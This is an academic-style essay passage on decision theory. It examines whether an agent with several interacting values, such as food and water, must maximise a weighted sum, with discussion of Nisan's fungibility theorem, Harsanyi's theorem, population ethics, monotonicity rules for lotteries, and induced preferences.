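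The other definitions disagree about whether the person who refused the coin flip between food and water is risk averse. Their utility, the number of days they survive, is jointly concave, so by that definition they are risk averse. But it is also the least concave utility function that represents their tastes, because it rises in a straight line when food and water increase together. By Debreu's benchmark, they are therefore exactly neutral. By Richard's test, they lean towards seeking risk, since they prefer a flip between 1000 of both and nothing to the original flip.

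Debreu's benchmark is also limited, because it can change with the range of amounts we consider, as Kannai and Selden (2010) explain in *Characterizing Law of Demand Violations for Separable Utility*. For instance, their formulas imply that 2√y − 1/x is the least concave function that represents its tastes if x can be arbitrarily small. If x is never below 1, the least concave function is (√y − 1/(2x) + ¾)². An agent that maximises the expectation of the first function would then count as risk averse instead of risk neutral, even though its choices would be the same.

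Sometimes there is no benchmark, even when the agent likes blends at least as well as equally good extremes. Suppose x is less than 2 and the agent ranks bundles by y/(2 − x). Equally good bundles then lie on straight lines that would all meet at (2, 0) if extended. Kannai and colleagues point out that no jointly concave function can represent these tastes, though there is a neutral function if x is certain and only y is at risk.

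The benchmark also fails when tastes are non-convex, as they are for an agent that cares only about the larger of two values. This agent finds (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good and (5, 5) worse, but a concave function can't be lower at the midpoint of two points than it is at both of them. So no agent with these tastes is risk averse in the sense of joint concavity. We can still say that one such agent is more risk averse than another. An agent with utility −1/max(x, y) would accept a sure (2, 2) in place of the aligned lottery, whereas an agent with utility max(x, y) would require a sure (5, 5). Yet both would choose the crossed lottery over a sure (5, 5).

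## Must several values be combined by a weighted sum?

Someone who turns down the coin flip between food and water gives up an average of 500 units of each for a sure 100 of each. An agent that maximised a weighted sum of the expected amounts would never do this, and *A fungibility theorem* argues that anyone with several values has reason to become such an agent. Nisan credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, whose earlier post is dated October 2010 on LessWrong's page on *utility functions*.

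Nisan wanted to show that people who break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms could get more of everything they value, on average, by choosing the right weights and sticking to them.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose someone has values v₁, …, vₙ and has to choose a policy, a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. Let vᵢ(p) be the expected amount of value i under policy p. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives at least as much of every value in expectation and more of at least one.

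The theorem needs one condition on the available policies. For any policies p and q and any probability λ, there must be a policy r such that, for every value,

vᵢ(r) = λvᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)vᵢ(q).

The agent can always satisfy this by tossing a weighted coin today to choose between p and q, as long as it doesn't care about the coin itself. The theorem says that any Pareto optimal policy then maximises

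c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ

for some weights that are not negative and not all zero.

With two values, we can prove this by drawing a line. Plot each policy at the point (s, t), where s is its expected food and t its expected water. Because the agent can mix policies, the set S of these points contains the straight line between any two of its members, so S is convex. Let (a, b) be a Pareto optimal point, and let Q be the region above and to the right of it, where s > a and t > b. No policy lies in Q, because it would beat (a, b) on both values. So S and Q are convex sets that don't overlap, and a standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem, says that some straight line c₁s + c₂t = k runs between them, with

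c₁s + c₂t ≤ k everywhere in S, and c₁s + c₂t ≥ k everywhere in Q.

Neither weight can be negative. If c₁ were, the sum would fall below k once we moved far enough to the right inside Q. The point (a, b) belongs to S, so its sum is at most k. It is also the corner of Q, so points in Q come as close to it as we like, and its sum must be at least k. Its sum is therefore exactly k, and no policy has a higher one.

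*Proof of fungibility theorem*, Nisan's appendix to the post, gives the argument for any finite number of values. It also includes the caveat that a Pareto optimal policy might not exist. For example, if someone can get any amount of food below 10 units but never 10, there is always a better policy than the one chosen.

The theorem relies heavily on the agent being able to toss a coin. Suppose there is no coin and the only options are (1000, 0), (0, 1000) and (100, 100). All three are Pareto optimal, but no weights c₁ and c₂ select (100, 100), because it scores 100(c₁ + c₂) and the better of the other two scores at least 500(c₁ + c₂). If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, the expected amounts are (500, 500). Then (100, 100) is no longer Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't require any weights to select it.

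Conversely, maximising a weighted sum always gives a Pareto optimal result if every weight is positive, as Treutlein explains in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. If some weights are zero, it guarantees only that no alternative is better on every value. For instance, someone who gives water no weight may choose (10, 0) when (10, 5) is available.

### Better on average, or better whatever happens

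The person who prefers (100, 100) to the coin flip is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but their policy is not Pareto optimal by the theorem's standard.

This person should still accept an offer to change the flip so that heads gives (1000, 10) and tails gives (10, 1000), because the supplies would then last 11.01 days instead of one. An agent whose utility rises with each value always accepts a change that gives it more of every value however the coin lands. But the original flip doesn't improve on (100, 100) in this way, because heads leaves the person with less water and tails leaves them with less food.

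There is a good case for always accepting improvements within an outcome. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend Strong Pareto, the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better along some dimension of value and at least as good along all the others. Ruth Chang had argued that this can fail when balance matters, because a life with more pleasure and just as much of everything else might be worse for being lopsided. Hedden and Muñoz describe two such lives by their scores for pleasure and meaning, (50, 50) and (100, 50). They reply that if lopsidedness makes the second life worse, we should count balance as a third dimension. The second life is then worse along that dimension, so Strong Pareto doesn't rank it higher. If balance isn't a dimension, it's hard to see why a life that is better in one way and worse in none should be worse overall.

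Balance can matter without being a separate dimension. Suppose we judge a life by adding the square roots of its scores. Then (49, 49) gets 14 and (100, 0) gets 10, so the balanced life ranks higher. More pleasure is still always an improvement if nothing else changes.

This defence doesn't extend to averages. Suppose someone judges lives by that square-root sum, ranks gambles by their expected score, and can choose between (49, 49) for sure and an even chance of (100, 0) or (0, 100). The gamble averages 50 on each dimension, but its expected score is 10, while the sure life scores 14. So a person can accept Strong Pareto for lives and still turn down a gamble that is better, on average, on both dimensions.

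Could a defender of weighted sums borrow the idea of a balance dimension? Hedden and Muñoz suggest scoring balance as −2 times the difference between the other two scores. If we do this for food and water and write B for the balance score, the number of days survived is exactly

0.501F + 0.501W + 0.25B.

This is a weighted sum with positive weights. The flip now has an expected balance of −2000, against 0 for (100, 100), so it is no longer better on every count. But as with the redefined kinds of happiness, we had to know how food and water interact before we could choose the new value. The new value is also odd, because a person with 1000 units of food and no water can improve their balance by throwing the food away, which doesn't seem to make them better off in any respect. Hedden and Muñoz mention a similar objection, known in debates about equality as the levelling-down objection.

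### The assumption in the footnote

A footnote in Nisan's post answers the food-and-water case, at least formally. It assumes that if the available actions all give the same expected amounts of the other values, the agent will choose the one with the highest expected amount of the remaining value. The person in the example, who has 3 units of water and prefers 3 units of food to a 50% chance of 7, violates this assumption because they don't maximise expected food even when their water is fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them.

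The product agent would take that gamble, but the participant who gave the example replied that the agent passes the test only when the amount of water is certain. The footnote requires the agent to maximise expected food whenever the *expected* amount of water is the same, and the agent doesn't always do so. The commenter who had proposed the food-and-water case accepted this reply.

This defence saves the theorem but makes it much less persuasive to anyone who doubts weighted sums. Consider a third option, a sure (500, 100). The flip has the same expected food and more expected water, so by the footnote the agent should prefer the flip to this option. The agent should also prefer this option to (100, 100), because it has more food and the same water. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must then prefer the flip to (100, 100). Two applications of the footnote therefore lead to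 the conclusion that the hiker rejects, before we draw any separating line. The hiker agrees that (500, 100) is better than (100, 100), since it lasts 100.6 days instead of 100.2, but won't swap (500, 100) for a flip that lasts one day.

The post also states more generally that anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises a weighted sum of their values. This is true given the footnote's assumption, but without that assumption the survival formula is a counterexample.

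The post's list of values includes everyone's total welfare and the continued existence of human civilisation. Many people would think it more important for civilisation to continue if the lives in it were good. If they are right, these two values interact and don't meet the assumption. The numbers of lives that two charities save in different countries are more likely to meet it, because saving someone in one country usually seems no less important when the other charity does well.

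Averages are also a better guide when an agent faces many small gambles and can pool the results. Suppose the hiker gets ten coin flips, each giving 100 units of food or 100 of water, instead of one flip for 1000. The expected amounts are still 500 of each, but the hiker will usually get some of both, and the expected survival time rises from one day to about 378 days. Since Nisan's theorem is about policies for a whole life, pooling makes it more plausible that someone should care about expected amounts. Pooling doesn't help with a gamble that is large compared with everything else the agent will ever have.

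Small stakes also help because, near any given outcome, a smooth utility function is almost a weighted sum, with its slopes as the weights. An agent at (5, 5) whose utility is the product xy should accept an even chance of (5.2, 4.9) or (4.9, 5.2), just as an agent with equal fixed weights would. Nisan thinks the theorem gives people a reason not to split their donations between charities. For a small donor this seems right even if the values interact, because their money will hardly change the slopes. But the slopes vary between outcomes, so the product agent gives x and y equal weight at (5, 5) but gives x nine times the weight of y at (1, 9).

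### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem shows that each Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, but not that the same weights fit every choice the agent makes. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected that someone could always choose Pareto optimal options without maximising any fixed weighted sum, because different sets of options might need different weights.

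His example was the Nash bargaining solution, a rule for dividing gains between two parties that picks the available division with the largest product of gains. Suppose some days offer every outcome with x + y = 10, and others every outcome with x + 4y = 20. The rule picks (5, 5) on the first kind of day and (10, 2.5) on the second. A weighted sum can fit the first choice only if the weights are equal, and the second only if y is weighted four times as heavily as x. Even then, the weights don't explain the choices. With equal weights, every outcome on the line x + y = 10 has the same score, so the sum doesn't favour (5, 5) over the others.

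Nisan answered that the agent should choose one policy for all the situations it might face, assigning a probability to each. If both kinds of day are equally likely, the bargaining rule gives 7.5 units of x and 3.75 of y on average. If the agent instead weighted y twice as heavily as x every day, it would take (0, 10) on the first kind of day and (20, 0) on the second, which averages 10 units of x and 5 of y. So the bargaining rule isn't Pareto optimal when we consider both kinds of day together.

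This is a good answer for anyone who only wants high averages. But suppose the agent will face just one of these days and its utility is the product. Whichever day comes, the bargaining rule gives it an outcome worth 25, and the "improved" policy gives it one worth nothing. The new policy is equivalent to the earlier coin flip between food and water, with the day in place of the coin.

The answer also makes the weights depend on beliefs. Suppose the agent now thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of the second kind of day. The bargaining rule gives (9, 3) on average, while weighting y twice as heavily as x gives (16, 2). Those weights were an improvement at even odds, but they no longer are because they now give less y. Nisan added a note to the post acknowledging the problem. Weights that improve on someone's current policy today might not have seemed an improvement yesterday, and it's unclear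 whether the person should use their present or earlier beliefs.

Wei Dai also objected that we might find the weights too late to use them. To find them, we might have to work out which combinations of values are achievable and choose an acceptable one, at which point we have already made the decision. Nisan conceded that the theorem doesn't help anyone work out their weights. The two also agreed that an agent whose policy happens to maximise some function doesn't have to decide by calculating expected values.

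A policy can also be Pareto optimal without being sensible. Another participant imagined ten values and three outcomes. Outcome A scores 100 on one value and 0 on the rest, B scores 99.99 on that value and 50 on the rest, and C scores 99.98 on that value and 45 on the rest. A is Pareto optimal and C isn't, since B scores higher than C on every value, but most people would prefer C to A. We could choose B if it were available and we could find it, but the participant's point was that a decision procedure might guarantee a Pareto optimal outcome and still usually choose A.

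### Harsanyi's theorem

Nisan compares the fungibility theorem to a result about combining the interests of different people, which the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a version with very little mathematics. It assumes that each person's ranking of lotteries and the moral ranking all satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Another premise, "Ex-Ante Pareto", connects the individual rankings to the moral one. Under this premise, a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that moral value is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

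In their example, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries and both like coconuts least. Consider two lotteries:

- an even chance that both get their favourite of these fruits or both get coconuts, and
- an even chance that Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. Let M be moral utility, with M = 0 when both get coconuts. Then

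½M(apple, strawberry) = ½M(apple, coconut) + ½M(coconut, strawberry).

The halves cancel, so the moral utility of giving both people what they like is the sum of two terms, one for each person. When Bob's fruit is fixed, the moral ranking must agree with Ann's, so her term is her utility for an apple times a fixed weight. The same holds for Bob. If Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8 and each has a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

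These two lotteries are the aligned and crossed lotteries, with people in place of goods. Ex-Ante Pareto therefore implies Fishburn's condition that the agent never cares how amounts are paired. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the premise with people who are each indifferent between 1 unit of utility for sure and an even chance of 2 or 0. It concludes that the group must be indifferent too. This holds whether everyone wins and loses together or some people win exactly when others lose.

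Nisan's theorem assumes less than Harsanyi's about the overall ranking, which doesn't have to satisfy the axioms in advance, but more about the values. Harsanyi adds up utilities, and a person is risk neutral in their own utility by construction. Nisan adds up whatever quantities are on the list, so the agent has to be risk neutral about those.

So Harsanyi's theorem allows only one of our two reasons. Following an objection by the economist Amartya Sen, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that utility might be a concave function of well-being, such as its square root. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.47, while a pair with 10 and 0 has about 3.16. The theorem is therefore compatible with risk aversion over each person's well-being and with giving priority to people who are badly off. It rules out interaction, because someone who thinks Ann's happiness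 matters more when Bob is happy prefers the aligned lottery and violates Ex-Ante Pareto.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists, including Rabinowicz, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who keep the Pareto principle for sure outcomes but reject it for lotteries. Others, such as Peter Diamond, deny that the moral ranking must satisfy independence.

Ex-Ante Pareto is more plausible for people than the equivalent principle is for food and water. If a lottery is better for Ann and for Bob, choosing something else gives each of them a worse prospect, perhaps against both their wishes. Food and water have no interests. When the hiker turns down more of both on average, nobody gets a worse prospect, because the hiker is the only person affected and expects to live longer as a result.

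### Total and average welfare

One of Nisan's proposed applications is to population ethics. The Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. According to the post, this conclusion is difficult to avoid if we care only about total and average welfare.

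The claim is right, or nearly so, for a weighted sum. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 100. If total welfare has any positive weight, a large enough population with a welfare of 0.01 each will score higher, because the total can grow without limit. We can avoid this by giving the total no weight, but then a single person with a welfare of 101 scores higher than the ten billion. The commenter who proposed the food-and-water case called this alternative the "blissful solipsist".

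The same commenter suggested a different utility function,

arctan(average) + arctan(total).

The arctangent rises with its input but never exceeds about 1.571. The ten billion happy people score about 3.13, while a population of people with a welfare of 0.01 each can't score more than about 1.58, however large it is. So this function avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, even though it depends only on the total and the average and always favours more of either. It handles the solipsist less well, because one person with a welfare of 201 still scores slightly more than the ten billion.

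Unlike in the food-and-water case, the two values in this counterexample don't interact, because the function adds one term for the average to another for the total. The theorem doesn't apply because the function is risk averse about each value when the amounts are positive.

Interaction alone wouldn't have been enough. Suppose utility is the total multiplied by the average, which is linear in each when the other is fixed. The ten billion happy people then score 10¹⁴, and a population with a welfare of 0.01 each overtakes them once it has more than 10¹⁸ members. The same happens with any utility function that increases linearly with total welfare when the average is fixed at a low positive level, because adding people at that average raises utility without limit.

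The post's claim therefore applies beyond people who maximise weighted sums, to anyone who wants more total welfare and is risk neutral about it even when the average is certain to be low. Such a person would have to give up ten billion lives barely worth living for an even chance of 21 billion such lives or just one. Someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion can reject that gamble without violating the expected-utility axioms.

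## What if the agent averages each value before combining them?

An agent could average each value first and then combine the averages with a formula such as xy, instead of adding them. The expected-utility agents discussed so far use the formula to score each outcome first and then average the scores. If u is the formula, the first kind of agent ranks lotteries by u(E[x], E[y]), and the second kind ranks them by E[u(x, y)].

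In the crossed lottery, an even chance of (9, 1) or (1, 9), each value averages 5. The order makes no difference to an agent that adds the values, but it does for other formulas:

| Formula | (9, 1) or (1, 9) for sure | Lottery, scoring first | Lottery, averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| xy | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| min(x, y) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| max(x, y) | 9 | 9 | 5 |

An agent that averages first rates every lottery as good as its blend, so it never rejects a lottery in favor of its blend. With the survival formula, it would choose the coin flip between food and water over a sure (100, 100), and live for one day.

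With max(x, y), however, this agent values the crossed lottery at 5 and each of its possible outcomes, (9, 1) and (1, 9), at 9. It therefore prefers both outcomes, each taken for certain, to the lottery, even though the lottery always yields one of them. An expected-utility agent never does this.

### Worse than either outcome

An agent that averages first can violate independence, because improving one part of a lottery can make the agent value the whole lottery less. Suppose the agent uses max(x, y) and has (1, 8) for sure, which it values at 8. If a coin toss instead gives the agent (9, 1) on heads, which it values at 9, and (1, 8) on tails, the averages are (5, 4.5), so the agent values the new lottery at only 5.

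With xy, the agent breaks independence in the other direction. It values (1, 10) at 10 and (9, 1) at 9. An even chance of the two averages (5, 5.5), which it values at 27.5. The agent therefore values this lottery at nearly three times a sure (1, 10), even though the lottery replaces half the chance of (1, 10) with an outcome it considers slightly worse.

The refusal with max(x, y) isn't an extreme form of risk aversion. Making an expected-utility agent more risk averse may change the utilities of (9, 1) and (1, 9), but the lottery's expected utility can't fall outside the range between them. Buchak's theory can't value the lottery below both outcomes either, because it starts with the utility of the worse outcome and never subtracts anything.

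An agent that averages first can satisfy the expected-utility axioms only if it ranks lotteries as a weighted sum would, because no other expected-utility agent finds every lottery as good as its blend. The agent's own formula doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If it uses √(x + y), it ranks lotteries by the average of x + y, as an expected-utility agent with utility x + y does.

An agent that averages first will still accept any option that raises the average of every value, as Nisan argues it should, provided its formula rises with each value. It doesn't need fixed weights to do this. Wei Dai's example, the bargaining rule that picks the largest product of gains, works this way when applied to expected amounts.

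### Rows and columns

It would be nice to have the advantages of both orders. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show why this is impossible if the values interact. They write a lottery as a table, with a row for each way that chance can turn out and a column for each value. The crossed lottery looks like this:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
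| Heads | 9 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | 9 |

Under row monotonicity, replacing a row with one the agent prefers improves the lottery, whatever the other rows contain. Column monotonicity is the same rule for columns, each of which is a gamble over a single value.

An agent that scores each outcome as xy before averaging satisfies the rule for rows but not the rule for columns. If x is certain, the agent doesn't mind whether y is 9 on heads and 1 on tails or the reverse. But if x is 9 on heads and 1 on tails, the agent prefers y to be high on heads too, because the lottery is then worth 41 instead of 9.

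An agent that averages x and y separately, then multiplies the averages, has the opposite problem. Its preference about what happens on heads depends on what would have happened on tails. It finds (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good when either is certain. But if a fair coin will give it (1, 9) on tails, it would much rather get (9, 1) than (1, 9) on heads, because the lottery is then worth 25 instead of 9.

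If an agent satisfies both rules, its utility must be a sum of separate terms, one for each entry in the table. Besides the two rules, this theorem assumes only that the agent's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and that increasing any entry is an improvement. André Nataf published the essential result in 1948 for tables whose rows were producers and whose columns were inputs to production.

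When x is certain, an expected-utility agent doesn't care which side of a fair coin brings the high amount of y. By column monotonicity, it must also not care when x varies. So it is indifferent between the crossed lottery and the aligned one, which gives an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1). The same holds for any other amounts, so its utility is additive by Fishburn's theorem about re-pairing.

But Li and colleagues don't assume expected utility, which makes their result awkward for its critics. With a single quantity, a theorist can give up independence and still require that a better prize on heads always improves the gamble, as Buchak does. With two or more values, no theory gives up independence while keeping both monotonicity rules.

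Their example is a manager who receives payments on two dates. She adds up the payments in each outcome and then gives extra weight to the worse total, for example by using Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². She will receive 2 on the second date if a coin lands tails, and she can choose whether heads or tails pays her 1 on the first date. Choosing heads gives totals of 1 and 2, which she values at 1 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25. Choosing tails gives totals of 0 and 3, which she values at 0.75, so she chooses heads. If the payment of 2 came on heads instead, she would choose tails. Her pessimism about risk makes her choice about the first payment depend on the second, even though she never meant the two dates to interact.

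The same would happen with food and water. An agent that adds x and y in each outcome and then applies r(p) = p² values the crossed lottery at 10 and the aligned one at 2 + ¼ × 16 = 6. So an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can care how values are paired even if its tastes are additive.

### Which rule to give up

Li and colleagues think that, other things equal, we should keep the rule for rows when the rows are risky events. A coin can't land both heads and tails, so what happens if it lands heads can't physically affect what happens if it lands tails. This argument persuaded Samuelson to accept independence. Different people can affect one another, though usually less than events at different times in one person's life do. Li and colleagues therefore find it most plausible to judge events with known probabilities separately, then events with unknown probabilities, then people,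 then times. Goods have no fixed place in the ranking, except that they come below uncertain events.

This supports scoring first for the hiker, whose food and water clearly affect each other. The ranking is informal, as they concede, and the details of a case can overturn it.

Allais would have rejected the argument for rows. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) says that defenders of independence usually split a lottery into two stages and ask the agent to ignore the part that both options share. Allais replied that the agent should judge the lottery as a whole, and that splitting it destroys that whole. Fishburn agrees with him when unrelated events determine the results of the two options, but finds independence attractive when the two stages describe how the payoffs actually arise. In the example with (1, 8), one coin toss determines the results of both options,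 and both give (1, 8) on tails, so even on Fishburn's view the agent that averages first needs to justify its choice.

Fishburn also reports an argument by Sen that mutually exclusive outcomes can affect each other psychologically. Someone who had a 10 per cent chance of one prize may see the prize they get differently because of what they missed. This is a reasonable worry about people, but it doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about how much food and water it has.

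We could also avoid the conflict by restricting the lotteries. If separate coins decide x and y, E[xy] equals E[x]E[y], so both orders give the same answer and the product agent satisfies both rules. Li and colleagues don't find such restrictions convincing in principle. If two rules seem right for every lottery in a restricted set but conflict when we add others, we should worry about at least one of them. The lotteries that cause the conflict here are ordinary, and include any in which one event affects both values.

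They suggest ways to make one rule or the other easier to follow. If we tell someone "on heads you get 9 units of food and 1 of water", we encourage them to judge each row. If we tell them "your food will be 9 on heads and 1 on tails", we encourage them to judge each column. Tossing the coin beforehand, without revealing the result, also draws attention to the rows. These techniques may be useful in an experiment, but they are also a reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's first reaction to a lottery.

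### Fair chances and fair outcomes

The assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem satisfy both rules. Two famous objections to the theorem each reject a different rule. Both objections concern fairness between two people, each of whom either gets a good (1) or doesn't (0).

Diamond compared giving the good to the first person for certain with tossing a coin for it. Exactly one person gets the good either way, so if we don't favour either of them, all the outcomes are equally good. Row monotonicity then implies that the two options are equally good. But Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance.

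In 1991 the philosopher John Broome compared the coin toss with a lottery in which either both people get the good or neither does. Each person has an even chance of getting the good in both lotteries, so by column monotonicity the lotteries are equally good. Broome argued that it is plausible to prefer the second lottery because it is certain to treat the two people equally.

If we use xy as a simple formula for someone who dislikes inequality, the two orders of averaging separate these views:

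| Lottery | Scoring first | Averaging first |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for sure | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

An agent that scores first has Broome's preference and is indifferent to Diamond's coin. Averaging first instead gives the agent Diamond's preference and makes it indifferent between Broome's two lotteries. Li and colleagues conclude that Broome's objection is stronger, other things equal, because Diamond has to give up the rule for rows. Diamond presented his case as a violation of independence, but they point out that it also violates this much weaker rule.

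Many people will find both objections persuasive. They could add the table's two columns and rank the lotteries by their totals of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, but they would then violate both rules. They could no longer judge a lottery by first ranking its outcomes, or by first ranking each person's prospects. That is inconvenient, but caring about both fair chances and fair outcomes doesn't seem incoherent.

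### When the averages come true

Averaging first makes more sense when the agent can pool many gambles, like the hiker with ten small coin flips. Suppose an agent plays the crossed lottery n times and cares about the product of its average amounts per round. For an agent that scores first, the expected product is

25 − 16/n.

This is 9 for a single round, 23.4 for ten rounds and 24.84 for a hundred. With max(x, y), the values are 9, about 5.98 and about 5.32. As n grows, the pooled outcome gets closer to a sure (5, 5), and the results of the two orders converge.

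Researchers make the same distinction in reinforcement learning when an agent learns by trial and error to collect several kinds of reward. They call scoring first "expected scalarised returns" and averaging first "scalarised expected returns". Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, recommend scoring first for a patient who will have a treatment once, and averaging first for a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use. According to *AETDICE* (2026), researchers who average first typically use a concave formula, which encourages balance between the averages. Averaging first makes learning harder because the agent must estimate the averages, and applying a non-linear formula to noisy estimates gives biased results. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method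 that overcomes this bias, so that the number of samples needed grows no faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

To show that the order can matter, Mertens and colleagues simulated three employees who share three toxic tasks over a month. The penalty for each employee rises steeply around a total dose of 400. An agent trained to score each month before averaging learned to rotate the workers and keep all three near the threshold. An agent trained to average the doses before scoring them protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third. The experiment used only three random seeds and a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so the algorithms may account for some of the difference. The researchers present it as an illustration and mainly argue that an employer should care about daily, monthly and long-term exposure at once, which neither order allows.

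### Packing for an unknown trip

An agent can also have good reason to rank a mixture below both of its parts, even if it faces the mixture only once. Suppose a traveller will go either skiing or to the beach, and either trip is worth 10 with the right luggage and nothing with the wrong luggage. If she knows where she is going, she packs for that trip and gets 10. If the chances are even and she has to pack before finding out, either suitcase gives her an expected value of 5, so she prefers either sure trip to the mixture.

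Economists call her ranking of trips an induced preference, because it results from a further choice that the description of the trips leaves out. In general, if she must choose an action a before learning the outcome o, a lottery is worth

V = maxₐ E[u(o, a)],

the expected utility of the best single action. A mixture can never be worth more than the weighted average of its parts. Whatever action is best for the mixture, she could also have taken it for each part separately, and she might have done better with another. If she could pack a bit of everything, for example, and that were worth 6 on either trip, the mixture would be worth 6, which is still less than 10.

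We can also describe the traveller as averaging first. Let x be the value of having packed ski clothes and y the value of having packed beach clothes. The ski trip is (10, 0) and the beach trip is (0, 10). Since she has to pack before she knows the destination, she averages each value to get (5, 5), then takes the maximum, 5. If she could pack after finding out, she would take the maximum in each outcome and then average, which gives 10. The order of calculation depends on whether she packs before or after learning the destination, and she should give up at most the difference, 5, to learn it before packing.

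*Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) uses choices of this kind to interpret a preference for learning things early. *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984) considers a slightly more general model. The luggage case needs Machina's model, under the classification in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015), because the choice of suitcase changes which trip is better.

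Ergin and Sarver give the example of a student who has to decide where to live before she knows which of two schools she will attend. Suppose school B is worth 10 if she lives near it and 7 if she lives near school A, while school A is worth 6 if she lives near it and 2 if she lives near school B. With even chances, her best choice is to live near A, which gives an average of 6.5. If she could find out her school first, the average would be 8. The mixture is better than a certain place at A, so she doesn't rank it below both of its parts, but having to choose a home before she knows her school lowers her average by 1.5.

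Ergin and Sarver also prove that any preference for early news that satisfies their axioms can be represented as if the agent were taking a hidden action before the remaining uncertainty resolves. The action might be buying a house, but it might also be preparing mentally or putting effort into a decision. So the representation alone doesn't show that the agent is really taking a concrete action, such as packing a suitcase.

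This kind of explanation can only account for why an agent dislikes mixtures. It can't explain why an agent that averages each value before combining them as xy values the crossed lottery at 25 but each of its outcomes at 9.

### Redescribing the trip

The LessWrong post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* argues that preparation is a reason to reject the independence axiom. Someone may prefer a laptop to a trip to Iceland, but prefer an even chance of a trip to Ecuador or Iceland to an even chance of a trip to Ecuador or the laptop, because in the first lottery they are certain to travel and can book time off and get ready.

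One reply in the discussion of *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information* was that independence still holds once we describe the outcomes properly. The same reply works for the luggage. A traveller who packs ski clothes has an even chance of "skiing with ski clothes", worth 10, or "the beach with ski clothes", worth 0. The sure trips are "skiing with ski clothes" and "the beach with beach clothes", each worth 10. Her lottery isn't a mixture of the two sure trips, so an expected-utility agent can rank it below both.

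This answer is convincing for luggage, because a beach holiday with only ski clothes is clearly worse. But a participant in the discussion objected that if an outcome includes the whole state of the world, even what someone remembers about their choice, then outcomes always differ. We could redescribe "(9, 1) for sure" and "(9, 1) after a coin toss" as different outcomes and call the second one worse. The independence axiom would then rule out nothing, because any refusal would be compatible with it.

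A reasonable test is whether the agent has a reason to care about the difference apart from the refusal we are trying to explain. The wrong luggage passes this test, and Diamond's coin toss may too, because people often think a fair procedure matters in itself. But if x and y are just amounts of two goods and the agent has nothing to prepare, (9, 1) after a toss is no worse than (9, 1) for sure.

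Redescription may not be the most useful approach, even when it is legitimate. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Faria da Costa argues that it is sometimes better to represent a concern about timing explicitly than to count it as part of a consequence. The Kreps–Porteus approach represents timing explicitly, and the agent can still carry out its plans consistently. For a traveller who only wants to know whether to pay for early news, a model with a suitcase and a date is probably easier to use than a longer list of holidays.

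### After the coin lands

An agent that averages first for no such reason has a more serious problem, because it may change its mind as soon as the coin lands. Suppose it uses xy and has (4, 4), worth 16. We offer it the crossed lottery, which it values at 25, and it accepts. Whichever way the coin lands, it values the result at 9. We then offer it (3.5, 3.5), worth 12.25, and it accepts again. It is now certain to have half a unit less of each value than it started with, which it could have avoided by refusing both trades.

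With max(x, y), the agent makes the opposite mistake. Before the coin toss, it would swap the crossed lottery for a sure (6, 1), because it values the lottery at 5 and (6, 1) at 6. After the toss, it would certainly have something it valued at 9 and would refuse the swap. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* examines whether arguments of this kind can show that rationality requires independence.

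The usual reply is that the agent should remember the risk it took. Machina (1989) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility has no reason to treat past risks as irrelevant. If the coin lands heads, the agent with xy should still count the (1, 9) it would have received on tails. Keeping (9, 1) leaves the averages at (5, 5), worth 25. Swapping it for (3.5, 3.5) changes the averages to (2.25, 6.25), worth about 14, so the agent refuses and avoids the loss.

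Whether averaging first is sensible depends on what the values are. If a coin toss has given Alice the last piece of candy, it's reasonable to refuse another toss because Bob has already had his chance. But suppose the hiker averages first, takes the coin flip between food and water, and gets 1000 units of food and no water. Someone then offers to exchange the food for 100 units of each. If the hiker counts the water they would have had on tails, they calculate that keeping the food is worth 501 days, while exchanging it changes the averages to 50 units of food and 550 of water, worth 50.6 days. So they follow their plan, refuse the exchange, and die after one day.

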